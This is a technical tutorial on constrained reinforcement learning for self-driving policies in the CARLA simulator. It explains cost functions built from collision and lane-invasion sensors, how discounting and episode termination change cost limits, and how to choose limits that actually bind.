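# Comparing constrained reinforcement learning methods on driving safety in the CARLA simulator

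## CARLA, constrained learning and what a benchmark adds

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving that researchers have used to train and test self-driving software since 2017. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator and compared three ways to build a driver. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program drives, receives a number after every step that measures how well the drive is going, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, which records safety violations, and sets a limit on it. Researchers train several methods in CARLA and compare the resulting drivers to test whether this limit produces cars that crash less and leave their lane less than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

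### How the simulator works

CARLA runs as a server with one or more clients. The server simulates the world and its physics and renders the images from the car's cameras. The client, usually a Python program, sends commands and receives measurements. In the 2017 version, a command set the steering between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right) and the throttle and brake between 0 and 1, with switches for the hand brake and reverse gear. The client can also reset the world, choose the weather, set the number of cars and pedestrians, and place the cameras. The car that the program drives is called the ego vehicle.

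CARLA simulates time in discrete steps. At each step the client receives an observation, computes an action and sends it to the server, which advances the world by a fraction of a second and returns the next observation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted ten steps per simulated second. In synchronous mode the server waits for the client before taking another step, so the car doesn't keep moving while a slow neural network computes an action. Synchronous mode returned in version 0.9.4, in March 2019, according to CARLA's list of releases.

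An observation can be a camera image, a set of measurements, or both. CARLA's first version offered ordinary colour cameras and two "pseudo-sensors", which gave the true distance and object class of every pixel. The server also reported the car's speed and position, the accumulated impact of its collisions, and the fraction of its footprint that lay on the opposite lane or the sidewalk. The last two measurements matter most for constrained learning, because a constrained method needs a record of violations and the simulator can supply one directly, without having to work out from an image whether the car has crossed a line.

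The 2017 release had two towns. Town 1, with 2.9 km of drivable road, was for training, and Town 2, with 1.4 km, was for testing. Scripted controllers drove the other cars, which kept to their lanes, obeyed lights and speed limits, and made simple decisions at intersections. Pedestrians wandered the town using a map that steered them towards sidewalks and crossings, but they could step into the road anywhere. If a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and, after a short interval, created another elsewhere.

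CARLA's home page now lists version 1.0 as the current release, with 15 maps, 26 vehicle models and Traffic Manager, a component that controls the other cars. It runs on version 5.8 of Unreal Engine, the commercial game engine that supplies CARLA's graphics. TIER IV (2026), the company behind the Autoware driving software, announced its contribution to version 1.0 in November 2026.

Any CARLA result needs to be reported with the simulator's version number, because versions differ in what they can simulate. According to the project's blog post *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), version 0.10.0 had a new physics engine, only one of the older numbered towns, and weather fixed at daylight, so nobody could have used it to repeat an experiment on driving through rain in Town 3. The older line continued alongside it, and MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*,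 announced another version on Unreal Engine 4.26 in September 2025. Version 1.0 restores the missing maps, but published research moves more slowly than the software. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still used version 0.9.15, which came out in November 2023.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In this literature it is nearly always a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities over actions instead of a single action. An episode is one drive, from a starting point to an end condition such as arrival, a collision or running out of time. The reward is the number the environment returns at each step. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their learning agent a reward with five terms. Speed and progress towards the goal raised it, while collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with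 the opposite lane lowered it.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount. A discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

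$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the drives that the policy $\pi$ might produce. We average because starting points, traffic and the policy's random choices vary between drives.

During training, the policy drives, the algorithm estimates which actions led to higher returns, and the network is changed to make those actions more likely. This takes a lot of driving. The 2017 agent trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving, which its developers described as little by the standards of the field. The agent drove badly. On the hardest task, navigation among cars and pedestrians, it reached its goal in 7% of episodes in the training town, compared with 83% for a network that imitated human drivers and 77% for a conventional pipeline of perception,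 planning and control.

The agent's record of violations is more instructive than its success rate. In that same setting, it drove an average of 17.8 km between collisions with pedestrians but only 0.58 km between collisions with cars, and it strayed into the opposite lane every 180 metres on average. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large negative reward for hitting a pedestrian could explain why those collisions were rarer. The rate of lane excursions resulted from five reward weights and an agent that had not learned to drive very well. The set-up gave the experimenters no way to specify in advance what rate they wanted.

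### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, gives them a place to state it. It leaves the reward alone and adds a cost $c_t$, a non-negative number that the environment emits at each step $t$ to register a safety violation. The expected cost has the same form as the expected return:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right]$$

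The experimenter chooses a cost limit $d$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A policy is feasible if it stays within the cost limit. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest return, so reaching the destination faster cannot make up for exceeding the limit. When there is more than one type of violation, each cost can have its own limit. The simplest cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for comparing safe driving methods, uses this cost. Better designs exist, but choosing among them takes care.

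The limit applies to an average, which is weaker than the word "constraint" suggests. Ignoring discounting, if the limit is five steps outside the lane per episode, a driver that stays in its lane for four episodes and spends 25 steps outside it in the fifth meets this limit. Zhang and colleagues also object that constraints on expectations let some unsafe drives through, and they describe stricter versions in which the limit applies at every step or from every starting state where safe driving is possible. Most methods compared in practice, including constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, use the average. The limit also does not hold during training. A learner has to exceed it many times to find out where it lies, which is one reason to train in a simulator.

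### A lane-keeping example

The older way to discourage violations is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, as the 2017 agent's designers did. An invented example on a winding road shows how this differs from a constraint. The reward is the number of metres travelled in a fixed time, the cost is the number of steps spent outside the lane, and the penalty is one metre for each of those steps. There is no discounting, and only three styles of driving are possible.

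| Driving style | Steps outside lane | Metres | Metres minus penalty | Metres, higher speed limit | Metres minus penalty, higher speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts every bend | 20 | 100 | 80 | 130 | 110 |
| Clips the tightest bend | 5 | 90 | 85 | 110 | 105 |
| Slows for every bend | 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

At the original speed limit, the driver that clips only the tightest bend scores best under the penalty, as its designer hoped. At a higher speed limit, the driver that cuts every bend scores best under the same penalty, because the reward for the extra metres now outweighs the penalty for the extra violations. A cost limit of five steps selects the middle style in both cases. The penalty fixes how many metres offset one violation, so its effect depends on how many metres a driver can gain.

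A penalty of two metres per step would have selected the middle style at both speeds, but the designer can find this out only by trying different penalties, and each try in CARLA is a full training run. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof of strong duality for the constrained problem, which means that with the right weight on cost, the penalised problem has the same best value as the constrained one. Lagrangian methods use this result by adjusting the weight during training, raising it while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. The proof applies to exact optimisation and gives no guarantee for a neural network that improves by small, noisy steps. The practical difference is therefore whether the designer sets the weight or the limit by hand.

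The argument for setting a limit instead of weights is that people can interpret it. An engineer can defend or dispute "at most one collision in fifty drives", and the limit keeps its meaning when the road or the reward changes. Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) add in *CRLLK* that searching over weights for each new scenario takes a lot of computing in a detailed simulator. They trained lane-keeping policies on Duckietown, a platform for small robot cars, with limits of 5 cm on average lane deviation and 0.02 on collisions per episode, and compared them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using fixed weights. With continuous steering, the constrained policy deviated by 3.1 cm on average, compared with 10.4 cm for fixed-weight PPO, and its collision cost was 0.05, compared with 0.34.

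Those differences are large, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The results average only two independently trained policies per method. The constrained policy stayed within its lane limit but exceeded its collision limit by a factor of two and a half, and a second version with discrete actions exceeded both limits, so neither was feasible by the experiment's own definition. The baseline was PPO with one fixed set of weights. The comparison therefore cannot show how a well-tuned penalty would have done, which is the alternative a practitioner would consider.

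The main advantage of a fixed penalty is simplicity, since any standard algorithm can use it unchanged. A Lagrangian method usually has to learn a separate estimate of future cost. It also has a multiplier with its own learning rate, which Zhang and colleagues set thirty times lower than the policy's to keep training stable, and the policy's objective changes whenever the multiplier does. Someone who already knows a good weight, or who cares only about a single scenario, gains little from this added complexity. Zhang and colleagues also propose a compromise, in which a fixed penalty factor applies only to cost above a limit set by the experimenter, so the weight doesn't have to be learned. They report that this method was effective and robust on their driving tasks.

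### Simulator, benchmark and protocol

CARLA is a simulator with no task of its own, though papers often report that a method "performs better on CARLA" as if the simulator were a test. A benchmark adds the tasks, routes, traffic and metrics. A protocol specifies how much training each method gets, how the experimenters choose its settings, how many times they train it, and which numbers they report.

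The benchmark in the 2017 CARLA paper consisted of four tasks, from driving straight down an empty road to navigating a town full of traffic. Each agent attempted every task in both towns and under two sets of weather, with 25 episodes per combination, for a total of 400 drives. A drive succeeded if the car arrived within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. Agents could ignore speed limits and red lights, which was a choice in the benchmark's design, since the simulator reported both. The protocol limited the reinforcement learner to 10 million steps and used one agent per approach for all the tasks. Settings came from the literature and from trials in a maze instead of a full search. In 2018 the developers released the suite for others to use, and CARLA (2018) presented it as a step towards a standard testing environment.

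That last choice involves the training seed, the number that starts the random processes in one training run. These processes affect many parts of training, including the network's initial weights, the actions the policy tries and the order in which it learns from past experience. With a different seed, the same algorithm trained on the same task produces a different driver, sometimes a much better or worse one. Each seed therefore gives one independently trained policy. Someone who trains five policies and drives each of them 100 times has 500 evaluation runs but only five independent training results for comparing algorithms.

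CARLA has its own traffic seeds, which are easy to confuse with training seeds. Recording the traffic seed is good practice, but it does not guarantee that a second run will match the first. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that the same traffic seed would reproduce the same behaviour of cars and pedestrians, but *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that identical configurations can produce different behaviour and that pedestrians move at random even under the same seed.

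The best-known benchmark built on CARLA is the CARLA Leaderboard. Foster and colleagues explain that driving systems must complete predefined scenarios within a given time and lose points for infractions such as collisions and running red lights. The Leaderboard gives a finished driving system a composite score. It does not set up a constrained learning problem, in which the learner receives a cost at every step and has to keep the total under an agreed limit. It also leaves the training budget and the number of seeds to the entrant.

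### Why results from different papers rarely line up

No constrained-learning suite for CARLA appears to be in wide use. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues listed MetaDrive and Learn-to-Race as the existing environments for safe driving, neither of which is built on CARLA. CARLA's home page points users to the Leaderboard and to tools for scripting traffic scenarios, but doesn't mention a suite with fixed costs and limits. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers and finds that reinforcement learning work in CARLA uses different observations, action spaces and reward formulas. It also catalogues the towns, traffic configurations and metrics. Constrained methods require researchers to choose a cost and a limit as well, and most papers build their own task.

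The effect on comparisons is severe, as collisions show. In the 2017 experiments, a collision ended the episode during training, but in testing the drive continued and the experimenters logged the collision. Two papers may both report "average collision cost" but calculate it differently. If one ends the episode at the first collision, its count can never exceed one per episode. If the other lets the car scrape along a barrier and adds a cost for every step of contact, a single accident can count as thirty.

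Limits have the same problem, because a smaller limit is not necessarily stricter. Gao and colleagues set their collision limit of 0.02 on an undiscounted count per episode. For most of their methods, Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on a discounted sum. At ten steps per second, a violation ten seconds into the drive would add about a third as much to that sum as one at the start.

Methods can still be compared within a single paper, where they all face the same task. Such comparisons are useful, but they require a lot of trust in one team, which designed the task, proposed one of the methods and set up the others. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a baseline did poorly because it is a poor method or because nobody tuned it for the new task. A shared benchmark suite would at least let other people test a better-tuned baseline on the same tasks.

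### Lighter simulators

The other obstacle is time. Foster and colleagues found that CARLA tends to run slower than real time. Their driving scenarios took around 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. For version 0.10.0, MattRoweEAIF reported peak speeds of about 25 frames per second. At that speed, with one step per frame, 10 million steps take more than four and a half days. A modest comparison of four methods with five training seeds each needs twenty such runs, or about three months on one machine. Ten million steps may also be too few, since Zhang and colleagues say the standard constrained baselines need tens of millions of interactions. CARLA runs faster in no-rendering mode, which turns off the graphics, but a policy that drives from camera images cannot use it.

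Many researchers therefore do some or all of their work in simpler environments. MetaDrive is a lightweight driving simulator with ready-made tasks for safe learning. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the policy received a short list of numbers about the car, its route and its surroundings instead of an image, and the cost was 1 whenever the car hit something or left the road. Safety-Gymnasium is the maintained successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In its standard tasks, simple robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, and there are no city streets. It is attractive because its tasks and costs are already defined, and because the original Safety Gym came with published baselines for the common constrained methods, which researchers can compare with new results.

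Results from a shared suite are comparable only if everyone uses the same settings, and Zhang and colleagues doubled MetaDrive's traffic density to make the task harder. Simulators that need less compute than CARLA still make it possible to train many seeds and to catch a broken implementation in an afternoon. A method that cannot keep a simple robot under its cost limit is a poor candidate for three months of CARLA time. Success with the simple robot is weaker evidence about CARLA than failure is, because a CARLA policy may have to find the lane in a camera image before it can stay inside it.

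## Recording violations and turning them into costs

CARLA provides records of violations but does not define a cost. The experimenter attaches sensors to the ego vehicle, collects their reports at each step, and writes a function that converts them into a numerical cost $c_t$. This function determines what counts as a violation and how many times each violation counts.

CARLA's *Sensors and data* lists the collision and lane-invasion sensors as "detectors", which produce data only when a particular event occurs, whereas cameras produce data at every simulation step. The client registers a callback, a function that runs whenever a detector reports an event. Each report includes its simulation frame number, so the program can match it to a step and record a cost of zero for every step without a report. If the policy chooses an action only every second frame, one learning step covers two frames,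 and the program has to either add their costs or keep the larger one.

### What the collision sensor reports

According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the collision sensor produces one event per collision per frame, so touching two cars in the same frame produces two events. Each event identifies the other object and gives the normal impulse, a vector that measures how hard the two bodies pushed against each other. The server also creates "fake" actors for things like buildings and bushes, so the program can look up what kind of object the car hit.

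According to a comment in CARLA's source file *CollisionSensor.h*, the physics engine divides each frame into substeps, so the sensor keeps a registry of collisions to avoid sending the same one several times within a frame. This is the reason for the once-per-frame rule. An older edition of CARLA's *Sensors reference* says only that a single step may contain several collisions, so anyone comparing counts across releases should check how each release handled duplicates.

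The registry does not merge events when contact lasts longer than a frame, so the count depends on the frame rate. Two seconds of scraping can produce 20 events at 10 frames per second and 40 at 20 frames per second. To count accidents, the program can merge events that involve the same object until, for example, one second has passed without contact. To penalise the duration of contact, it can keep every event and multiply the number of events by the length of a frame. Either method is defensible if the paper specifies it.

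CARLA's collision sensor may miss some collisions. According to Tenable's vulnerability entry *CVE-2024-33903*, the sensor mishandles some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles in versions through 0.9.15.2, including 0.9.15, which researchers were still using in 2026. A missing event does more damage in constrained learning than in ordinary testing, because training does not discourage a collision that adds no cost. Before training, it is worth deliberately driving the ego vehicle into a pedestrian, a cyclist, a wall and a parked car to check that each impact produces an event.

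The collision event doesn't assign fault. A car hit while waiting at a red light gets the same kind of report as a car that drove into the one ahead. The program can separate most of these cases by comparing the two vehicles' speeds and positions just before contact. If it doesn't, some of the measured cost comes from collisions caused by the scripted traffic, which no policy can avoid entirely.

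### What the lane-invasion sensor reports

The lane-invasion sensor registers an event when the car crosses a lane marking and lists the markings crossed. It uses the map's OpenDRIVE file, which defines the geometry of roads and lanes, rather than the road surface that the cameras show. According to CARLA's documentation, where the two disagree, the sensor can report lines that are not visible on the road.

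The code for CARLA's lane invasion sensor tracks the four corners of the vehicle's bounding box, although the documentation describes the calculation in terms of the space between the wheels. In each frame, the code compares each corner's position with its previous one and records any lane markings in between. During an ordinary lane change, the corners usually cross the line in different frames, so one manoeuvre can produce up to four events. A car that drifts halfway over the line and stays there for a minute moves only two corners across and produces at most two events. Counting events would therefore rate the drifting car as safer than the one that changed lanes properly.

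CARLA's *LaneCrossingCalculator.cpp* contains the test for whether a corner has crossed a marking. The test returns nothing in these cases:

- Either position is on a road inside a junction.
- The two positions belong to different roads or road sections, a case that a comment in the code marks as still to be handled.
- Both positions are off the road.
- Both positions are in the same lane.

A car that cuts the corner at a junction produces no lane events there. A car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane or along the sidewalk also produces none once it has finished crossing the line. Leaving the road can trigger an event if the map has a marking at the edge, but that event has the same form as one for moving between two lanes. The code also excludes shoulders from the lanes it searches, so pulling onto a shoulder looks like leaving the road.

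Legal lane changes are easier to handle because each lane marking in CARLA has a field that records whether traffic rules allow a change to the right, to the left, both ways or not at all. *LaneMarking.h* stores this field with the marking's type, colour and width. The cost function can use it to ignore permitted crossings, but must work out the direction from the car's movement because the event doesn't include it. A permitted crossing can still be dangerous if another car is alongside, and the marking contains no information about other cars.

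Measuring the car's position at every step is usually better for lane-keeping than counting events. CARLA's *3rd. Maps and navigation* describes waypoints, which are points on the map that give a lane's position, orientation, width and markings, and whether the lane is inside a junction. The program can use a waypoint to calculate how far the car is from the centre of its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide and parallel to a 3.5-metre lane can be 0.85 metres off centre before its side reaches the line.

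The program must measure this distance from the route's prescribed lane. If it uses the nearest lane instead, the measured deviation falls back to zero as the car settles into the oncoming lane. A separate off-road cost can use CARLA's definition, which treats a location as off-road when it is not in a driving, bidirectional, cycling or parking lane.

### Counts per step, episode, kilometre and route

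A count of violations means little without the amount of driving that produced it, which can be measured in several ways. In the following hypothetical test, three drivers each attempt a one-kilometre route 100 times at ten steps per second. Leaving the road ends the episode, but a collision doesn't. The hesitant driver spends most of its time standing still, the brisk driver always finishes the route, and the erratic driver soon leaves the road.

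| | Hesitant | Brisk | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| Distance driven | 20 km | 100 km | 10 km |
| Steps | 300,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Routes completed | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Collisions per episode | 0.15 | 0.18 | **0.10** |
| Collisions per km | 0.75 | **0.18** | 1.00 |
| Collisions per 10,000 steps | **0.5** | 1.8 | 10 |
| Collisions per completed route | 1.5 | **0.18** | undefined |

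Ranking the drivers by collisions per kilometre reverses their ranking by collisions per episode. The erratic driver has the fewest collisions per episode because it rarely drives far enough to meet another car. The hesitant driver has the fewest collisions per step because standing still adds steps with little risk.

The constraint normally limits the total cost per episode, because $J_C$ is defined that way. A car that never moves can therefore satisfy almost any collision limit, so results should include collisions per kilometre and the share of the route completed as well as the cost per episode. When routes differ in length, averaging per-route collision rates gives a 200-metre route the same weight as a two-kilometre one. Dividing total collisions by total kilometres weights the routes by distance.

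Rates can also cover different periods of an experiment. Zhang and colleagues report both an episode cost and a cost rate for SpeedLimit, a toy environment where a car incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 1.5 m/s and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. Their Lagrangian method has an episode cost of 7.28 and a cost rate of 0.06, but 7.28 costly steps out of 500 would be a rate of about 0.015. Either the episodes were much shorter than the maximum, or the rate includes driving from earlier in training, when the policy was worse. In the second case, the reported rate could be about four times that of the final policy.

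The safest practice is to log the raw events, including the frame, the other object, the impulse, the car's position and the markings crossed. Other researchers can then recompute the costs under their own definitions, and the same log can be used to calculate the infraction penalties in a driving score.

### Binary and graded costs

Zhang and colleagues prefer a binary cost because it carries over to different driving tasks without "cumbersome reward and cost shaping". It is also easy to interpret, since a total cost of five means five unsafe steps on any road.

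A binary cost has the disadvantage of treating minor and severe violations alike. If the constraint allows ten speeding steps per episode, a driver can exceed the speed limit by 1 km/h or by 40 km/h in each of those steps and incur the same cost. If going faster earns more reward, the optimal policy drives at the higher speed. A graded cost that adds up the excess speed at each step would total 10 in the first case and 400 in the second. Grading also makes it easier to learn from small improvements, since reducing the excess from 40 km/h to 30 km/h lowers the cost immediately, while a binary cost stays at 1 until the car is back under the speed limit.

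Grading violations by severity makes the limit harder to interpret. An average excess of 10 per episode could mean a trivial violation in every episode or a dangerous one in every fortieth. The scale may also rank accidents wrongly if it uses collision impulse, which depends on the mass of both bodies. A 1,500 kg car that rolls into a wall at 1 m/s and stops exchanges an impulse of about 1,500 newton-seconds. If the same car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s and carries them along, the impulse is only about 700. A cost proportional to impulse would therefore be about twice as high for the bump against the wall. If severity matters, the program should first separate collisions by the type of object hit, such as a pedestrian or a wall, and then grade them within each type by impact speed.

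### One summed cost or a limit for each rule

Many experiments add all violations into one cost. With the MetaDrive cost that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, an average episode cost of 3.29 could come mostly from collisions or mostly from driving onto the grass. In CARLA, a sum of collisions and steps outside the lane would let a driver offset one extra collision by staying in its lane for one more step. The experimenter can give collisions a weight of 100, but then has to justify counting one collision as much as 100 steps outside the lane. The constraint was supposed to replace a similar judgement about how many metres of progress offset one violation.

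Setting a separate limit for each rule prevents a policy from offsetting a collision with careful lane-keeping. Reporting each cost separately also shows which rule a policy breaks, as in Gao and colleagues' Duckietown experiment. With separate limits, however, a Lagrangian method usually needs a multiplier and an estimate of future cost for each rule.

Separate limits can also conflict. If a delivery van blocks a lane bordered by a solid line and the limit on illegal crossings is zero, the only feasible policy is to wait behind the van forever. An experimenter who sets several limits should first check that a driver can meet them all and still finish the route. A rule about the order of events, such as stopping before entering a junction, needs a cost function that tracks what the car has already done. Linear temporal logic, the formal language behind the PPO-LTL study's costs, is one way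 to write such rules.

### Limits on a total and limits on each step

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of constraining the cost. A cumulative constraint is the standard CMDP limit, $J_C(\pi) \le d$. An instantaneous constraint limits the cost of every action separately:

$$C(s_t, a_t) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\epsilon$ is the largest cost allowed in one step. With a binary cost and any $\epsilon$ below 1, the instantaneous constraint forbids every unsafe step, so safe episodes cannot offset an unsafe one.

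The per-step form suits violations that the next action can still prevent. A car at 49 km/h in a 50 km/h zone can stay within the limit by not accelerating. The form does not suit collisions, because a car needs time to stop. At 10 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², it needs two seconds and ten metres. One step before impact, every available action leads to a collision, so no action can satisfy the constraint. The dangerous decision came about twenty steps earlier, when the cost was still zero.

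Safety Layer, one of the methods in SafeRL-Kit, illustrates the difficulty. It learns a linear model of the next step's cost and replaces any action predicted to be unsafe with the nearest one predicted to be safe. In MetaDrive, its average episode cost was 12.91, compared with 3.29 for Feasible Actor-Critic, which limits the cumulative cost from every starting state where safe driving is possible. Safety Layer succeeded in 73% of episodes and Feasible Actor-Critic in 68%, so part of the reduction in cost may have come from reaching the destination less often. Zhang and colleagues attribute Safety Layer's higher cost to both errors in the linear model and the single-step horizon, but their experiment, which used five training seeds, does not separate these explanations.

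### When the cost comes too late

A common objection to collision costs is that the cost function returns 1 only after the sensor reports an impact, which is too late to help the car brake. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They say that constraints on expected cost still permit unsafe states and offer no protection while the vehicle is learning.

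Constrained algorithms usually address part of this objection by training a cost critic, a network that estimates the total future cost from the current state. With a discount of 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen in 20 steps contributes $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ to this estimate, so an accurate critic predicts a high cost two seconds before impact, while the car can still brake. But the critic has to be trained on collisions to become accurate, and it can be badly wrong in situations that are rare in training. It therefore works only for a policy that has already crashed many times in simulation, which rules it out for a learner that must avoid its first crash.

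Hu and colleagues add a short-term constraint to the usual long-term one. They use predefined rules to mark a state as infeasible if a collision has happened or is imminent. A validation network takes a short trajectory $\tau^n$ of $n$ steps and outputs a number $B_\pi(\tau^n)$, which should be zero or less if every state in the trajectory is feasible and positive otherwise. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return that meets both conditions:

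$$C_\pi \le b \quad \text{and} \quad B_\pi(\tau^n) \le 0$$

One condition is the usual limit $b$ on expected cost over the whole drive, and the other is short-term. Each has its own Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty during policy updates. The short-term condition can flag a dangerous approach even when the drive's total cost is within its limit, for example when a driver tailgates but has so far avoided a collision.

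At ten steps per second, the car in the braking example needs 20 steps to stop. If the horizon length $n$ is five steps and the rules mark only the last moments before impact as infeasible, the check can pass a trajectory from which a crash is already unavoidable. A longer horizon gives more warning, but predictions about other road users become less accurate further ahead.

Hu and colleagues report higher success rates in MetaDrive than existing methods. Their approach cannot guarantee safety during training, although they say it ensures it, because the validation network can make mistakes and the multiplier discourages violations without blocking them. A controller that overrides dangerous actions would come closer, but it also depends on predicting the danger correctly. Recovery RL does this with a second policy that takes over when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. When Zhang and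 colleagues compared five methods in MetaDrive, Recovery RL had the highest success rate, 78%, but also the highest episode cost, 14.18. They suspect that errors in the risk estimate caused the high cost.

A simpler remedy is to charge for near misses. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the car ahead is 20 metres away and the ego vehicle is approaching it at 10 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds. A binary cost can charge 1 whenever it falls below two seconds. A graded cost could be

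$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{time to collision}}{2\text{ s}}\right)$$

which is zero at two seconds or more, 0.5 at one second and 1 on contact.

Near misses are useful for learning because they happen more often than crashes. If a policy crashes in 1% of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, in which case the algorithm would estimate the risk as zero. The same batch might contain dozens of near misses.

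Time to collision can miss tailgating, however. A car following one metre behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing. A second cost for following distance covers this case. The simple formula also assumes that the vehicles are in line, so handling crossing traffic at a junction requires predicting both paths.

CARLA's obstacle detector can supply part of the measurement. It projects a capsule-shaped region ahead of the car and reports the distance to any object inside. The default distance is five metres, which the ego vehicle covers in half a second at 10 m/s, so a two-second warning at that speed requires 20 metres. The default radius is half a metre, narrower than a car, so the detector can miss an obstacle that the car's front corner would hit. Using the simulator's record of all vehicles' positions and speeds avoids both problems.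 The cost function can use this information even if the policy drives only from camera images.

A near-miss cost is a substitute for the collisions that the experimenter cares about. A policy may keep a generous distance and still hit pedestrians who step out from the side, or it may drive close to other cars and never touch them. The evaluation should therefore also report actual collisions, whichever cost the algorithm trains on.

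### How termination and discounting change the limit

Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. An episode then has a total cost of either 0 or 1, so the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability $p$ of a collision:

$$0 \times (1-p) + 1 \times p = p$$

A limit of $d = 0.1$ allows the car to crash in 10% of episodes.

If the episode instead continues after the impact and the car pushes against a wall for 50 steps, with a cost of 1 at each step, the accident has a total cost of 50. If every accident is like this one, a limit of 0.1 allows a crash in only one episode out of 500. The same limit is then 50 times stricter than it is when the episode ends at impact.

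Discounting has the opposite effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step $t$ adds $0.99^t$ to the cost measured from the start of the drive, so later collisions count less.

| Event | Undiscounted cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collision at step 50, episode ends | 1 | 0.61 |
| Collision at step 300, episode ends | 1 | 0.05 |
| Contact for 50 steps from step 50 | 50 | 23.9 |
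| Contact for 50 steps from step 300 | 50 | 1.9 |

A discounted limit of 0.1 therefore permits a driver that crashes at step 300 in every episode. Any certain crash that ends the episode after about step 229, or 23 seconds into the drive, falls below the limit. On a two-minute route, that covers most of the drive. Raising the discount to 0.999 increases the cost of the crash at step 300 to 0.74, but the cost critic then has to predict much further ahead, which makes its estimates noisier.

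This calculation applies when the algorithm measures expected cost from the start of the drive, but some implementations average over other states too. The off-policy Lagrangian method that Zhang and colleagues describe averages the predicted future cost over states in its memory of past driving. If the memory held only drives that crash at step 300, the average would be about 0.32, well above a limit of 0.1, because the states just before the crash have predicted costs close to 1. A paper should therefore state the discount and which states the algorithm averages over, since readers can't tell from the limit alone whether a policy that is certain to crash would be allowed.

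When costs are spread evenly over a long drive, the discounted total is roughly the cost per step divided by $1 - \gamma$, or 100 times the cost per step when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Five steps outside the lane in a 1,000-step episode are a rate of 0.005 per step, so an undiscounted limit of 5 corresponds to a discounted limit of about 0.5. Collisions are rarely spread so evenly, so measuring both totals on recorded drives is better for them.

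Ending the episode at a collision also changes what the policy learns, because a policy that crashes early in every attempt never practises the rest of the route. The original Recovery RL design assumes that an episode ends at the first violation, but Zhang and colleagues found that stopping early made the driving skills too hard to learn. They let the drive continue and kept the original formula for predicted risk, which excludes violations after the first, so repeated contact cannot raise the predicted risk far above 1.

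When several violations share one cost, termination can give a crash a lower total cost than continuing to drive. For example, a driver that is about to spend 30 steps outside its lane to get past roadworks would add 30 to the total, whereas hitting a barrier would add 1 and end the episode. The reward lost by ending the episode early may outweigh this difference, but the cost function itself still favours the crash. A separate limit on collisions removes this loophole.

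### Choosing a limit that binds

A limit tests a constrained method only if the unconstrained policy would exceed it. Suppose ordinary PPO, trained on reward alone, is outside its lane for an average of 3 steps per episode, and the experimenter sets a limit of 5. Every method can then meet the limit by maximizing reward alone. A Lagrange multiplier falls while the cost is below the limit, so it settles at zero, and PPO-Lagrangian then solves the same problem as PPO. Any remaining difference between them comes from implementation details and random seeds.

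The first step in setting a cost limit is to train the unconstrained policy with several seeds and measure its cost, using the same cost function, termination rule and discount as the constrained runs. If the average is 40 steps outside the lane but individual seeds range from 25 to 60, a limit of 20 would bind for every seed, but a limit of 30 would not.

Researchers have to leave this reference policy unconstrained or report how they constrained it. Zhang and colleagues used TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as their reference. In SpeedLimit, it broke the speed limit at almost every step, so almost any limit on cost would bind. In MetaDrive, they also put the cost signals into the reward, because learning to drive would otherwise have been too hard for the agent. The MetaDrive reference was therefore already penalized for violations, so its cost understates what a policy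 trained on progress alone would incur.

The experimenter also needs an estimate of the lowest cost that a useful driver can achieve. If CARLA's scripted driver can complete the same routes, it gives a better estimate than a parked car, which may have no violations but makes no progress. If the scripted driver averages 2 steps outside the lane because of a tight bend or an error in the map, a limit of 1 may be impossible to meet without stopping. In this example, limits of 20, 10 and 5 would all lie between the two references. Testing several limits takes a lot of compute, but a method that does well at 20 may fail at 5, and an experiment with only one limit would miss this.

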